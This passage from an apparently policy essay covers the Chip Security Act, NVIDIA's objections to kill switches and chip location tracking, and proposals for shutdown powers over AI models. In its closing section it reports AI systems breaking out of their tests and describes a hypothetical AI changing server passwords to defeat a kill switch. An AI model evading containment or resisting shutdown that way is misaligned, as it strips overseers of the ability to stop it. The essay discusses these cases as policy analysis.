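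Congress has put these limits in a statute, and nothing on the chip would enforce them. The bill does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need new hardware, so the first ones will probably be software or firmware. The CAIS Action Fund sees this as an advantage because companies could add the checks to existing chips with an update. Under the definitions used here, that makes the control updatable, with the manufacturer holding the keys. A later government that wanted more control would need a new rule and the manufacturer's help, whether voluntary or compelled, much as the FBI needed Apple's.

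One advantage of laws over wired-in limits is that a legislature can correct them. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so it could add a real ban on kill switches to the next one and remove the ban just as easily the year after.

The bill has had little trouble in Congress. A House committee approved an earlier version 42–0 in March, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. In July the Senate's defense bill was set to include the measure and two others, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). One of the others would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

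Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle until he signaled his support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the chip measures in the defense bill, and Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, expected the combined bill to appear within days. It is not yet law. Lawmakers were still pressing for passage on December 5 (EconoTimes, *House Panels Release Huang Record, Urge Export-Control Law by Year-End*, 2026), and the negotiators could still change the clause about kill switches.

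### NVIDIA's objection and its interests

In its statement against kill switches, the best-known objection to chip controls, NVIDIA argues partly on the basis of consent. It compares a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides you shouldn't be driving. It does not object to features such as remotely wiping a lost phone, because the owner chooses to use them. The company also lists uses of its chips, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, where a mistaken shutdown could kill people.

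The engineering argument is good. A switch that can stop every chip is a very attractive target, and anyone who steals the keys can do whatever the government could. But the parking-brake comparison is less useful against proposals to control only data center chips, and it does not apply to chips that only report their location.

NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in the outcome. It earns as much from a smuggled chip as from a legal one, and the CAIS Action Fund quotes Sacks saying that chip companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. NVIDIA's trade group called the location requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and a cosponsor of the Act, says NVIDIA's representatives told him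 in technical discussions that of course the company could meet them. The representatives never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

Having an interest doesn't make NVIDIA wrong, and its interests have been shifting. Faisal reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still made $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. On November 30 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software as a condition of doing business. No new law required this. The software can track chips for US government audits, but a year earlier NVIDIA had presented it as an optional tool for customers who wanted to monitor their own chips.

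Congress should probably expect location checks to be extended in the same way. CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and found that checking location by timing signals was at least as cost-effective as physical inspection in all of them. That is a good reason to choose signal timing, but the system would also be cheap to extend. Once every exported chip responds to regular signals from trusted servers, requesting more information from it would cost very little.

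Foreign buyers have already reacted to features that don't exist. On July 31, 2025, two weeks after Washington agreed to let NVIDIA sell the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain supposed backdoors in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that remote shutdown technology was mature. NVIDIA denied that the chip had backdoors. Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying the H20.

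The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a backdoor in NVIDIA's chips, and it had a motive to raise suspicion, since China wants its companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic makers. But Chinese buyers had no good way to check NVIDIA's denial. The Chip Security Act was then only a bill, and proposing it was enough to make the suspicion plausible.

A factory-set cap would need the same trust as an updatable one. A buyer can't tell by looking at a chip whether its limits are permanent or whether a hidden key could change them, and even a sincere promise from the company would not persuade a rival government. The joint design and random inspection that Aarne and Petrie recommend for flexHEG would therefore be almost as necessary for a fixed chip as for an updatable one.

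### Off-switches for models

While Congress was disclaiming kill switches on exported chips, some of its members were proposing them for AI models at home. In July 2026 a bipartisan House group that included Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order to advance work on a kill switch. The proposals followed a summer in which AI systems had broken out of their tests, and supporters were concerned about runaway AI.

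The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece against Lieu's bill, describes a scenario in which the AI has changed the passwords on its servers. A switch that depends on those servers would then be useless. This is one reason to want the switch in hardware, which the AI can't reach as easily. A power over models could therefore lead to a power over chips.

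Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches*, a CSET guide for policymakers, that refineries and chemical plants have long used emergency shutdown systems. They explain that people could intervene in AI at many levels, from blocking one internet address to cutting the power to a whole data center. The person or company with technical control of the switch at each level may not be the AI's developer. To issue a sensible order, officials would have to know where the incident started, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, and whom to call.

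They would also need somebody to decide whether an incident had occurred, and a captor could do the most damage at that step. A refinery's shutdown system responds to a measured pressure or temperature, which anyone can check afterward, but there is no comparable gauge for dangerous behavior in an AI model. As the Fable order showed, a company and a government can look at the same demonstration and disagree about whether it revealed a cyber weapon or a few minor bugs.

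Frazier's main complaint in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) is that the proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Lieu's bill would give the power to a department whose head serves at the president's pleasure, like the two agencies that were supposed to guard the Clipper keys.

The public seems to want the government to have this power but to distrust the officials who would use it. Frazier cites a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted AI development paused. Yet in September 2025 the Pew Research Center found that only 17% of Americans trusted the government in Washington to do what is right most of the time or just about always, down from 77% in 1964. About a quarter of Republicans and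 a tenth of Democrats trusted it, with a Republican in the White House, so the figure partly measures whether people like the president. Trust that depends on who won the last election is a poor basis for hardware that will still be in use after the next election.

Officials who order a company to shut down a model still depend on its staff, who can tell the public, as Anthropic did in June. Operating licenses on the chips would let officials shut the model down without them. That might save hours in stopping a runaway AI, but if the ministry were captured, its target would have that much less time to respond.
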